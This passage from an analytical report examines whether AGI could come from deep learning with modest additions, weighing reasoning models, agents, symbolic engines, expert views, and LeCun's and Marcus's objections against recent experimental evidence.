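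But people might not have to discover the algorithm themselves. *Prosaic AI*, a page of notes on Issawiki, lists several ways prosaic AGI could happen. There may be nothing deep about intelligence, or there may be a simple core algorithm that training finds inside the network, given enough compute. It may also be possible to do everything people do, including AI research, without understanding it, much as AlphaGo plays Go. Bensinger's hypothetical is no objection to prosaic AGI if training can find the core algorithm, but it is a strong one if only a person with a theory of intelligence could, because few people are looking for such a theory. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* describes modern AI engineering as building enormous networks and training them on enormous amounts of data, with the old ambition to understand minds largely gone.

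### How developers train reasoning models

The possible additions can be roughly ordered from those that leave the method unchanged to those that replace it. With any of them, the system passes the composition test if it still learns and reasons mainly with neural networks descended from today's.

Using more data and a larger network does not change the method. Reasoning models add reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and they reason at length when used. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024 but kept most of how it trained the model secret. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published how it trained a comparable model, R1.

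DeepSeek began with a pretrained language model and gave it problems, mostly in mathematics and programming, whose answers software could check. For each problem the model wrote a group of attempts, each with its working before the final answer. In the simplest form of the scoring, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The training program then compares each attempt's reward r with the rest of the group:

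$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s},$$

where r̄ is the group's average reward and s its standard deviation. If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and s is 0.43, so each correct attempt gets about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The program adjusts the parameters to make the tokens of attempts with positive values more likely and the others less likely, and limits how far the model can move in one update. Nobody marks the individual steps of the working. Habits that tend to end in right answers, such as checking a result or starting again after a mistake, simply become more common.

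DeepSeek trained an experimental version of its model without any prepared examples of reasoning. During training, the share of problems it solved on a single attempt at the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71%, and its answers grew much longer. The released model, R1, needed more steps, partly because the experimental model's working was hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek first trained the base model on a few thousand worked examples and applied reinforcement learning. It then used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 good solutions, retrained the original base model on these and about 200,000 examples of other tasks, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning.

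Long reasoning helps because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much computation it can do for each token. When it writes out its working, each token becomes input for the next, so the model can carry an intermediate result through thousands of further steps. Users can also ask for many attempts and take the most common answer, which raised the experimental model's score to 86.7%.

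Both additions pass the composition test easily. The model is still a transformer, and training still changes its parameters in small steps according to a measured score. The network also does all the reasoning, however long it takes.

### Whether this was scaling or a new idea

People who see reasoning models as a continuation of scaling point out that reinforcement learning is older than language models and that researchers had been prompting models to write out intermediate steps since about 2022. OpenAI reported that o1's accuracy improved steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more computation for each answer, so developers had two more quantities to scale.

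The method also depends on what pretraining has already produced. If all eight attempts at a problem fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. Yang Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that base models given many attempts per problem solved at least as many problems as their reasoning versions. This suggests that the training mostly made existing abilities reliable, though other researchers have argued that longer reinforcement learning adds new ones.

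The other side can point to the size of the improvement. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the AIME problems on a single attempt, against 12% for its earlier model GPT-4o. A forecaster in 2023 would not have predicted this from the pretraining curves alone. Researchers had known the ingredients for years without getting such a result, so somebody had to work out how to combine them. Reinforcement learning also changed the aim of training from predicting what people wrote to reaching the right answer by any route, including routes that nobody has written down. It needs answers that a program can check, so its gains may be spread less evenly across subjects than those from pretraining.

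The second side has the better case on forecasting. The improvement depended on a discovery, and a scaling law for text prediction can't be used to predict when a discovery will happen. But the discovery was small by the standard of Christiano's definition. It needed no new account of intelligence, and companies could apply it to the models and chips they already had. Christiano had also written in 2016 that a superhuman prosaic AGI would most likely come from reinforcement learning, so supporters of the idea did not stretch the term afterwards to include o1.

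### Tools, agents and memory

Agent software gives a model a goal, runs the commands the model writes, returns the results and repeats this until the model stops. The model's tools may include a search engine, a calculator and a programming environment. An accountant who uses a calculator still decides what to add up and what the total means. Likewise, an agent passes the test if the model chooses the steps. It comes closer to failing when people have written the plan into the surrounding software and the model only fills in the parts they left open.

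Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call agentic AI a necessary paradigm and contrast it with scaling one "monolithic" model. Their simplest argument compares a single model with a team of K specialists and a router that sends each task to the right one. The single model has to learn a function of D dimensions, while no specialist has to handle more than d, a much smaller number. With N training examples, and constant factors left out, they estimate the ratio of the team's error to the single model's error as

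$$K \cdot N^{\frac{1}{D}-\frac{1}{d}}.$$

With 10 specialists, D = 20 and d = 5, the team's error is still about a quarter larger than the single model's after a million examples, but less than half as large after a billion. This result depends on the router making almost no mistakes and on the single model not using the structure of its tasks. The second assumption is hard to accept, because the paper gives each task a simple low-dimensional structure that a large network might well learn.

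The conclusion doesn't count against deep learning, even if it is right. Liao and colleagues give the coding assistants Codex and Claude Code as early examples of agentic AI, and both rely on language models for their reasoning. A system of several neural networks is still made of neural networks, so a change of "paradigm" in Liao and colleagues' sense passes the composition test.

Adding lasting memory also leaves the method as deep learning, whether the memory sits in a database or in the network's parameters. *My AGI Threat Model: Misaligned Model-Based RL Agent* argues that an AGI must keep updating its knowledge while it runs, so that it can pick up an idea in one conversation and refer back to it indefinitely. One commenter found it implausible that developers would have to build this in, because they thought the field had concluded from GPT-3 that a model trained beforehand on enough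 variety would learn how to learn. But they also thought that updating the model while it runs "isn't terribly non-prosaic", so both views stay within known methods. Whether networks can keep learning without losing earlier skills is a separate question.

### New learning rules and symbolic engines

Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, adjusts it in small steps that lower the loss. Evolution is an alternative in which a program makes random changes to many copies of a network, keeps the copies that do best and repeats. Learning rules modelled on biological neurons are another alternative. They change each connection according to the activity on either side of it.

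Researchers have already tried such things. *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* lists networks that learn to train other networks, networks that can edit their own weights, simulated evolution of network designs, and biologically plausible learning rules. None has replaced gradient descent in training the largest models, but a replacement could plausibly come from the same research community.

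The composition test does not automatically settle this case. If engineers keep layered networks and still reduce an error step by step, but find the steps in another way, the system is a descendant of present ones and passes, perhaps narrowly. If the new rule works in a machine with no layers and no overall measure of error, the method is different, even if the builders call some of the machine's parts neurons. A narrow pass would also be of little use to a forecaster, because the scaling laws describe networks trained by gradient descent, and a rule that learned the same skill from a thousandth of the examples would have its own scaling curve.

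Adding an explicit symbolic engine is the first change that can make a system fail the composition test. A language model that calls a theorem prover to check a step still passes, because it uses the prover as a tool. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (2024) is harder to classify. It proves geometry theorems with a symbolic engine, and when the engine gets stuck, a language model suggests an extra point or line to add to the diagram. The combination solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems, while the engine alone solved 14. The language model supplied the inventive part, but the engine produced every proof. An AGI built this way would fail the test or, at best, be a mixed case.

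### The 2020 poll

A November 2020 post on the forum LessWrong let readers put probabilities on a list of questions about AI. Its definition of AGI was almost the same as this report's, and it gave three mutually exclusive ways AGI could come about: from deep learning with small variations, after one to three more insights on a similar level to deep learning, or after more than three such insights.

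The post's example of a small variation was "GPT-N + RL + scaling", meaning a later GPT model with reinforcement learning and more scale. This fairly describes o1, which came out four years after the post. So by a criterion written down in advance, reasoning models do not count as an insight as big as deep learning. For the other two possibilities, the post wrote only "Self-explanatory".

One commenter asked what would typically count as an insight on the level of deep learning, and offered a list. The past examples were the invention of reinforcement learning and the original mathematical model of a single neuron. The future examples included a successor to backpropagation (the calculation that tells gradient descent how to change each parameter), a successor to the main family of reinforcement learning algorithms, an alternative to the standard artificial neuron, and a full simulation of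 a brain. The commenter ranked other advances below deep learning, such as an elegant way to learn from sight and sound together without labels, or a way to stop small changes to an image from fooling a classifier. The commenter considered automated search for network designs a borderline case.

The list shows how much the answers depend on what counts as a breakthrough. It leaves out the transformer, then three years old, although Alexander's evolutionary tree gives the transformer its own branch. A full brain simulation might need no insight, only better scanners and a lot of computing power. The commenter also wondered whether people who expected more than three breakthroughs were counting the smaller advances. If so, they could have agreed about every remaining step with someone who chose "small variations".

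Another reader, who was not an AI scientist, considered deep learning a very big deal and was surprised that so many people thought AGI needed more insights on that level. The reader suggested, charitably, that these people did not think deep learning was a big deal. The probabilities in the poll therefore combine at least two opinions, about how much is still missing and about how big an advance deep learning was.

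Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson, April 20, 2016* (2016) used the same unit four years earlier. It records the view of that foundation, which funded work on AI risk, that a few more advances roughly as significant as deep learning might solve most or all of the remaining problems. The economist Robin Hanson disagreed because the brain seems to have many modules with different structures. The more modules a task uses, the less an improvement to any one of them helps, and complex systems usually improve by many small changes. If he is right, counting big insights is the wrong way to measure how far away general intelligence is. But a large network can form specialised parts during training, so a complicated finished system does not show that people had to invent each part.

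### Where Sutskever and Hassabis stand

Ilya Sutskever helped create AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, and later became OpenAI's chief scientist. Xataka's *Mientras miramos hacia OpenAI y Anthropic, la auténtica revolución de la IA*, a Spanish profile of his current company, credits him with the idea that more parameters, data and compute would bring enormous leaps in ability. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that the age of scaling was giving way to an "age of research", this time with big computers. He doubted that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, and thought models generalise much worse than people do.

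This puts him high on the ladder, where the way a network learns has to change, but still within deep learning. He has not become a pessimist about AI. In a speech at the University of Toronto, quoted in TechRadar's *Quote of the day by ex-OpenAI chief scientist and SSI co-founder*, he said that the day will come when AI does everything people can do.

His company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), has not disclosed its architecture or training method. Xataka reports that Nvidia invested $5 billion in it in July 2026 and takes this as a sign of progress. The inference is weak, since Nvidia sells chips and gains when more laboratories need them. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) covers the hardware side of the deal, which suggests at least that his research still needs a lot of compute. In August, Globes' *SSI could be set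 to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) described the expected product as a language model, and unnamed experts speculated that it updates its weights as it reads. Sutskever himself had said nothing. If the experts guessed correctly, SSI's new method is a language model with a different way of remembering, and it passes the composition test.

Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, also thinks a few breakthroughs are missing, but he expects them soon. In an April 2026 interview summarised in Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, he said continual learning, memory, reasoning and consistency were unsolved. Better reasoning and consistency could come from more of the training that produced o1. Memory and continual learning belong in the middle of the ladder unless they turn out to need a new learning rule. In another interview that month,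 he called compute the biggest bottleneck, according to the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). Compute can be the bottleneck even if breakthroughs are missing, because researchers need it to test ideas as well as to train larger models.

In December 2025 he put AGI five to ten years away, and during 2026 he shortened this to three to five. In October 2026 he told the Wall Street Journal that he expects it within two to three years, in an interview reprinted in Mint as *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. By AGI he means a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain, which is a demanding definition. Tom's Guide attributes part of his confidence to progress with agents. It also reports that he admitted using urgent language partly so that governments and the public would take AGI more seriously, which is a reason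 to give the exact years less weight than the direction of the change.

Hassabis and Sutskever both say that scaling alone is not enough. Their statements are much better evidence against the strong version of the scaling hypothesis than for the view that deep learning is only an indirect help, which people sometimes quote them to support. The missing pieces Hassabis lists are abilities to add to present systems, and nothing Sutskever has made public rules out a neural network.

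### Fixing the boundary in advance

Critics can fairly object that supporters of the direct route count every addition as deep learning after it has worked. Critics said that language models lacked memory, tools and reinforcement learning, and each became "just deep learning" once companies had added it. But critics can be just as flexible. Someone who has always said that AI needs symbolic methods can point to a language model with a programming environment and claim to have been right. Both sides can avoid this problem by writing down which additions would make it a different method before they know the result.

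Compute is a tempting measure but a bad one. The symbolic reasoner with a neural network for vision might spend 99% of its operations on processing images, and the network would still do none of the reasoning. Something like the following rules would work better:

1. **A date for known techniques.** Any method that researchers had published by the end of 2026 counts as known, and an AGI that combines only such methods is prosaic. A later method counts as new, whoever invents it.
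2. **A rule for learning.** The system acquires most of its skills by step-by-step adjustment of layered networks to improve a measured score. A new way of finding the steps is allowed, but a machine that has no such networks fails.
3. **A removal test.** Engineers replace the networks with the best available alternative, restore them, and then do the same with everything else. The direct route requires that performance on unfamiliar tasks falls much further without the networks.
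4. **A mixed verdict.** If the system collapses without either part, neither side wins.

The removal test gives sensible results in the easy cases. An agent can do almost nothing without its language model, but without its calculator it just makes more mistakes in arithmetic. AlphaGeometry still solves 14 of its 25 problems without its network but cannot complete a proof without its engine, so by this test the engine is the core of the method.

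Rules about the finished machine can settle the argument only after someone has built an AGI. Hassabis has proposed a way to recognise AGI, which Kanchwala calls the Einstein Test in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, but a system could pass it using any method. To learn something sooner, the two sides need predictions about the additions. The 2020 poll asked for a good one, namely whether scaling will stop improving AI before developers reach AGI. It distinguished between developers running out of compute or data and gains levelling off while developers can still continue scaling. A supporter could also name an ability, such as learning a new job over several months, and a year by which a language model with known additions will have it. A critic could name tasks that no such system will manage by then.

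The two sides should also say how broad a claim they are betting on. It is fairly safe to predict that the first AGI will contain neural networks that acquired most of its knowledge through training. But that prediction would come true even if AGI required a new learning rule that took twenty years to find, a delay nobody could have predicted from the progress of today's models.

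## The objection that text prediction cannot model the world

Yann LeCun could accept that bet, but he thinks LLMs won't lead to AGI because they lack a world model, an internal representation from which a system can predict what will happen, including the results of its own actions. He shared the 2018 Turing Award for his part in creating deep learning, and he has no doubt that machines will one day match people in every domain. Gary Marcus has a broader objection, doubting that neural networks of any kind can reach AGI unless engineers combine them with explicit symbols.

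LeCun combines an argument about errors with others about data and planning. The one about errors has aged worst.

### Errors that multiply

An LLM bases each token on those it has already written. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides of a lecture at Harvard, supposed that each token has a chance e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. If the errors are independent, an answer of n tokens is still correct with probability

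$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n.$$

| Chance of error per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

LeCun concluded that this was "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He was more careful in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from the same month, where he called independence "a very strong assumption". The assumption is strong because the preceding text nearly determines most tokens, and the risk is concentrated in a few difficult choices. An answer that is twice as long need not contain twice as many difficult choices.

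The formula also treats the first error as fatal. Suppose instead that a model slips with chance e at each token, but once it has slipped, it notices and gets back on track with chance r at each token. In a long text, the probability that it is on track at any given point settles at

$$\frac{r}{r+e}.$$

With e = 0.001 and r = 0.05, that is 98%, however long the text gets. The numbers are invented, but they show that LeCun's conclusion depends on setting r to zero. Reasoning models do correct themselves, and o1 became more accurate the longer it reasoned, whereas the formula predicts the opposite.

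LeCun has since adjusted his position. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with the Google executive Manyika, he said that some systems write many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best. He called this a very primitive form of search and said that such systems are no longer pure LLMs. The description doesn't fit DeepSeek's R1 very well, since R1 corrects itself within a single answer. For the composition test, it hardly matters whether a system is a pure LLM, because neural networks both produce the candidates and choose between them.

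Part of the argument still holds for long tasks. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord examined data from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, and found that the data fit a constant chance of failure per minute of task fairly well. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would then complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. But newer agents fail at a much lower rate per minute than older ones, so this decline in success on longer tasks limits a particular model much more than it limits LLMs in general.

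### What a child sees

The data argument compares what an LLM has read with what a child has seen. A large model may train on about 20 trillion tokens. At 3 bytes each, that makes

$$2\times10^{13} \times 3 = 6\times10^{13}\ \text{bytes},$$

or 60 terabytes (TB). A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry 2 megabytes (MB) a second, the child has received

$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2\times10^{6} \approx 1.15\times10^{14}\ \text{bytes},$$

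or 115 TB, nearly twice as much.

LeCun used to describe a much wider gap. On the Harvard slides, he gave the LLM 20 TB and the child 1,100 TB, and wrote that the child had seen 50 times more data. He assumed that the optic nerves carry 20 MB a second. The forum post *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* checked his figures and found an estimate closer to 2 MB a second. Training sets have also grown. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports on a talk in which LeCun put both quantities at about 10¹⁴ bytes. The ratio has fallen from fifty to around two or less, yet he draws the same conclusion, so his argument probably never depended much on the ratio.

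The sum does show that a model trained on most of the internet hasn't had vastly more experience than any person when experience is measured in bytes, contrary to what people tend to assume. But bytes measure storage, and an hour of looking at a wall takes up as much storage as an hour of watching someone repair a bicycle. Text is also a summary that people have already made of the world. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) makes this point in favour of LLMs, which only have to imitate the much smaller model of the world that people have put into words, whereas vision models have to start from raw input.

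When Fridman raised the same objection, LeCun agreed that language is more compressed but argued that this favors video. A network that learns by predicting hidden parts of its input needs redundancy, because it can only predict a missing part that is related to the visible parts. This is a good reply, but it shifts the argument from the quantity of data to the patterns the data contains. Children born blind also pose a difficulty for the byte count, because they miss nearly all of the 115 TB and still learn to reason and talk. However, they can touch things, move around and hear, so their case is not evidence against LeCun's broader view that intelligence needs some contact with an environment.

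LeCun estimates that people upload 16,000 hours of video to YouTube every half hour. A shortage of visual data would therefore be easy to fix, and companies already train their models on images and video as well as text. So his objection must be that the usual training method can't extract a world model from this data.

### How JEPA learns

LeCun explains that an LLM can assign a probability to every possible next token, but nobody knows how to do that usefully for every possible next frame of a video. If a camera pans across a room, a model might predict that a wall and a lamp will appear, but it can't predict the texture of the carpet. LeCun told Fridman that he and his colleagues at Meta had spent about ten years trying to get models to learn good representations by predicting pixels, and called the effort "a complete failure".

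His alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts a summary of the missing part. For video, one round of training works like this:

1. The training program takes a short clip and hides the same region in every frame.
2. A neural network called the encoder converts the damaged clip into a list of numbers, its representation. A near-copy of the encoder does the same with the complete clip.
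3. A second network, the predictor, estimates the complete clip's representation from that of the damaged clip.
4. The program measures how far the estimate is from the actual representation and adjusts the first encoder and the predictor to reduce the distance.

With x for the damaged clip, y for the complete one, E for the encoder, Ē for its copy and P for the predictor, the loss is essentially

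$$L = \lVert P(E(x)) - \bar{E}(y) \rVert^2.$$

Because the loss compares summaries, the encoders can leave out unpredictable details. In LeCun's example of a car driving past trees on a windy day, the representation can record that leaves are moving without recording where each leaf is.

This creates a new problem called collapse, in which the encoder produces the same numbers for every clip, so the prediction is always perfect but the network has learned nothing. One remedy is to let the copy's parameters slowly follow the first encoder's, without training the copy directly. This works, although LeCun acknowledges in his slides that researchers don't completely understand why. Another is to penalize the network when the numbers hardly vary from clip to clip or when several of them carry the same information.

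To use the system for planning, engineers also give the predictor an action, such as turning a steering wheel by ten degrees. The system can then predict where several sequences of actions would lead and choose the one that ends closest to its goal. Engineers have planned rocket trajectories this way since the 1960s, using equations instead of a trained network. Longer plans need several levels of detail, since nobody planning a trip from New York to Paris works out every muscle movement in advance. LeCun said in 2024 that nobody knew how to train a system to learn those levels.

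JEPA is a form of deep learning, since it consists of layered networks trained to reduce a loss, and an AGI built around it would easily pass the composition test. LeCun's arguments are therefore reasons to doubt that progress in LLMs shows how close we are to AGI. People who quote him as a critic of deep learning have misunderstood him.

### What JEPA has shown so far

The most direct evidence for LeCun's approach comes from a test that psychologists use with babies. Quentin Garrido and colleagues at Meta (2025) showed models pairs of videos, one physically possible and one impossible, such as an object vanishing behind a screen, and checked which video gave the larger prediction error. V-JEPA, a video version of LeCun's approach, picked out the impossible one 98% of the time on one benchmark, while models that predict pixels and LLMs with vision scored close to the 50% expected from guessing.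 But later in 2025, Meta released a harder version of this benchmark, on which the video models it tested scored about chance and people were still nearly perfect.

V-JEPA 2, also from 2025, controlled robots. According to its developers' summary, quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, they gave it general training on video and then trained it on less than 62 hours of unlabelled robot recordings. Given only a picture of the goal, it could then pick up and move objects with robot arms in two laboratories from which it had no data. That is impressive for so little robot data, but the general training had used over a million hours of video. This is about sixty times as many hours as a four-year-old has been awake, and the child can do far more. If the data argument counts against LLMs, it counts against V-JEPA 2 as well.

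A mathematical result from May 2026 gives conditions under which a JEPA finds the true variables behind what it observes, such as an object's position and speed. According to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026), David Klindt, LeCun and Randall Balestriero proved this for LeJEPA, a recent version, when those variables follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Within the class of worlds they considered, the guarantee holds for no other distribution. They also tested LeJEPA on a simulated robot arm with two joints. When the training images covered the arm's positions evenly, the network's representation gave the joint angles with an R² of about 0.95, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. When the images came from an arm pursuing a goal, R² never rose above 0.5. This is a problem because a useful robot spends most of its time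 pursuing goals. Tech Times also describes a second preprint from LeCun's circle, in which current world models were brittle.

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and started AMI (Advanced Machine Intelligence) Labs. Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* reports that the company raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 and quotes its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, saying that it starts with fundamental research and can't release a product in three months. At that point it had no product or research result of its own, as LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* notes. The article also describes an earlier model by LeCun and several engineers who later joined him. That model has 1.6 billion parameters and reportedly matches 2-billion-parameter vision-language models with about a third of the decoding operations, a gain in efficiency more than in ability. Newer work includes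 a New York University method, described in NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026), that lets a world model adjust to surprises while planning. This is promising basic research, but so far JEPA has done much less than LLMs on the kinds of work that define AGI.

Predicting pixels has gone better than LeCun expected. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 (2025) generates scenes, frame by frame, that a user can walk around in for several minutes. LeCun still considers pixel prediction the wrong problem, according to Leiphone's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲* (2026), a Chinese report on a lecture he gave at a computer vision conference. Genie 3 doesn't prove him mistaken, because realistic video can still get the physics wrong, but it weakens the claim that generative models can't learn to predict the visual world at all.

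### Marcus and the missing variables

Marcus's *Deep Learning*, an appraisal from January 2018, lists ten weaknesses and concludes that deep learning will need other techniques alongside it to reach AGI. His central argument concerns compositional generalisation, the ability to understand new combinations of familiar parts. Someone who learns a new verb can immediately follow an instruction to do it twice. Marcus thinks people can do this because they have rules with variables, so a rule for "do X twice" works for any verb. He argues that neural networks handle cases that fall between their training examples well but do badly on cases outside that range.

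For example, in an experiment he published in 1998, he trained a small network to copy binary numbers, but used only even numbers, which end in 0. The output unit for the last digit was never trained to produce a 1, so when the network received an odd number, it still ended its copy with a 0. A person would guess the rule "repeat the input", which works for any number.

In 2017, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni found the same weakness in larger networks that translated commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. The networks got more than 99% right when the test commands were a random sample of all possible commands. When the training data included "jump" only on its own, they correctly translated about 1% of the commands that combined it with other words.

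Neural networks have since overcome much of this. In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google had an LLM break each command into simpler ones and solve these in order. With 14 examples in its prompt, the LLM got at least 99% right on a version of the same test where the test commands need longer outputs than the training commands. Lake and Baroni themselves reported in 2023 that a transformer trained on many small tasks of this kind generalised about as systematically as people, though it still failed completely on outputs longer than those in its training. Any current chatbot can also use the word "schmister" as soon as it is told that the word means a sister between the ages of 10 and 21. Marcus had given this as an example of learning a concept from a verbal definition, which he wrote that deep learning had no way to do.

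In 2018 Marcus wanted to combine networks, which are good at perception, with symbolic systems, which are good at applying rules. More recently he has argued that companies have quietly done so. In a July 2025 essay on OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4, he pointed out that such models do better when they can write and run Python programs, and a Python interpreter is a symbolic system. The interpreter does help, but the network decides what to compute and writes the program, including its variables, and he had earlier given reasons to doubt that a network could do this well. By the removal test, the network is still the core. Marcus also has not accepted that the combination is enough. In September 2026 the Spanish newspaper Expansión reported that he denied that GPT-6 Astra was AGI.

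### Looking for world models inside networks

LeCun's claim that LLMs lack a world model is partly about what happens inside them, and researchers can test it with probes. A probe is a small model trained to read a particular fact from another network's internal activity. If it succeeds, the network contains that information in some form.

Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on the move lists of 20 million random but legal games of Othello. It received only the names of squares, with no description of the board or the rules. Its top prediction was an illegal move only about once in 10,000 times. From the network's internal activity, a probe could classify each square as empty, black or white with an error rate of 1.7%, against about a quarter for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. Li and colleagues also changed this activity so that the probe's output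 matched a different board. The network's predicted moves then fit the altered board with 0.12 errors on average, compared with 2.68 when they left the activity alone. So the network had a model of the board and used it, although it had learned only to predict the next move.

Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark (2023) found something similar in a real LLM. They gave the text-trained model Llama 2 the names of places around the world and used a linear probe to read each place's latitude and longitude from the model's activity. The probe's R² was about 0.91, not far below LeJEPA's score for the robot arm under good conditions. The tasks are too different to rank the models, but the result makes it hard to argue that text prediction produces no model of physical space. Gurnee and Tegmark did not test whether the LLM could use its map to plan a trip.

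Keyon Vafa and colleagues found that transformers that predict well can still do badly when used for a related task. In 2024 they trained transformers on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The models almost always gave legal turns and reached the destination. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map that the directions implied, it contained streets that don't exist, and closing 1% of the streets cut one model's accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%. In 2025 they trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, which it learned to predict very well. When they then trained it to output the forces on the planets, its answers did not follow Newton's law and implied a different wrong law for each sample of solar systems.

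These were small models with narrow training, and the results may not apply to large language models. Together with the Othello experiment, the results suggest that networks trained on prediction build as much of a world model as their predictions require. An Othello player needs to know the whole board to avoid illegal moves, but a system can predict a planet's next position using rules of thumb that have nothing to do with gravity.

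### The puzzle experiments

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested whether reasoning models can carry out long plans. They used four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise step by step. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves. The researchers compared reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 with versions that answer without long reasoning.

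On easy puzzles, the ordinary versions did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, but both kinds scored zero on puzzles beyond a certain size. Near that size, the reasoning models began to use fewer tokens, although they had plenty left. Telling them the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi barely helped. Marcus wrote an essay about these findings titled "A knockout blow for LLMs?"

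Alex Lawsen of Open Philanthropy replied within days. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, because the rules don't allow six or more pairs of people to cross in a boat for three, and the models had received a zero for failing to solve them. Long solutions to the Tower of Hanoi also exceeded the models' output limit. When he asked instead for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one.

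The complaint about impossible puzzles is right, and the one about length holds only for the larger puzzles. A Tower of Hanoi with fifteen disks takes 32,767 moves, which would not fit within the limit of 64,000 tokens, but one with ten disks takes 1,023 moves, or perhaps 10,000 tokens. The models also failed on river crossings that need only 11 moves, and neither reply explains that. Writing a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi shows that a model knows the method, but such programs are common online, so the model may be repeating one it has seen.

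LeCun's formula accounts for some of the collapse, since one wrong move spoils the whole answer. With independent errors in 0.1% of moves, a model would solve 88% of the seven-disk puzzles but only 36% of the ten-disk ones. If that is the main problem, correcting errors should solve it. In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues had a small LLM complete the 20-disk version, all 1,048,575 moves of it, without a mistake. Each call to the model produced a single move, and the software repeated the call until one answer was a set number of votes ahead of every other. If there are two candidate answers, each vote is wrong with chance e, and the winner needs a lead of k votes, then the wrong answer wins with probability

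$$\frac{e^k}{e^k + (1-e)^k}.$$

With e = 0.002 and a lead of three, the chance of a wrong move is about 8 in a billion, which leaves a 99% chance of completing all the moves correctly. The method requires errors to be mostly independent, the same assumption LeCun's argument uses to conclude that the model will fail.

However, Meyerson and colleagues had chosen the strategy and divided up the task themselves. Marcus could fairly say that their voting software is the sort of symbolic machinery he has been asking for. The result shows that a small error rate does not make long outputs impossible, but it provides little evidence about whether an LLM can devise a long plan of its own.

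### Mathematics and computer use in 2026

LeCun's Harvard slides listed reasoning, planning, mathematics and tool use among the things LLMs are not good for. The mathematics item is now out of date. FrontierMath's hardest tier has research-level problems with answers that software can check, and the best model solved about 5% of them when the tier launched in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43, as the Chinese technology site QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The next month OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unpublished model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. The Next Web, in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, reported OpenAI's warning that results without a Lean proof could contain errors.

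Retrieval of memorised solutions can't explain proofs of new results, at least those that Lean has confirmed. Marcus can point out that Lean is a symbolic system, though it only checks proofs that a network has found. The proofs are weaker evidence against LeCun's main argument, because mathematics consists of discrete symbols and a program can often give the model feedback on whether it succeeded. He always said that token prediction suits symbols better than it suits the physical world, even if he badly underestimated how much it could do with them.

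Operating a computer is closer to his idea of a world model, because the system has to anticipate what a click will do. In the OSWorld benchmark, a model is given a task on a real desktop, sees screenshots, and controls the mouse and keyboard. In 2024 the best model completed 12% of the tasks and people completed 72%. In March 2026 OpenAI reported 75% for GPT-5.4 on a revised version. Some of that improvement has nothing to do with understanding a screen, since Epoch AI found in 2025 that about 15% of the tasks needed only a text terminal and that many more could largely be done with short programs. People also designed desktops to be predictable, and mistakes there are usually easy to undo.

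LeCun's favourite examples of what is missing are physical, such as a ten-year-old who can clear a dinner table without practice or a teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours. AGI in the sense of matching people at cognitive work doesn't require these physical skills, so he could be right about robots but wrong about AGI. He would answer that people also rely on mental models of physical things when they sit and think, for instance when they imagine how to build something out of wood. Testing whether an LLM has such models doesn't require a robot. An engineer could describe an unfamiliar machine to the LLM, ask what will happen if a certain part breaks, and then break the part to check the answer.

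## The objection that neural networks learn too slowly and then stop learning

LeCun's example of a teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours also illustrates a complaint about how networks learn, which would apply even to a network with a good world model. Critics may mean that networks need far more examples than people do (poor sample efficiency), or that models stop learning once companies release them (no continual learning). They may also mean that a high test score shows skill, whereas intelligence is how efficiently a system gains new skills. These claims are largely independent, since a system could need enormous amounts of practice and still keep learning for decades, or it could learn a new game in minutes and forget it by the next day.

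### How many examples a network needs

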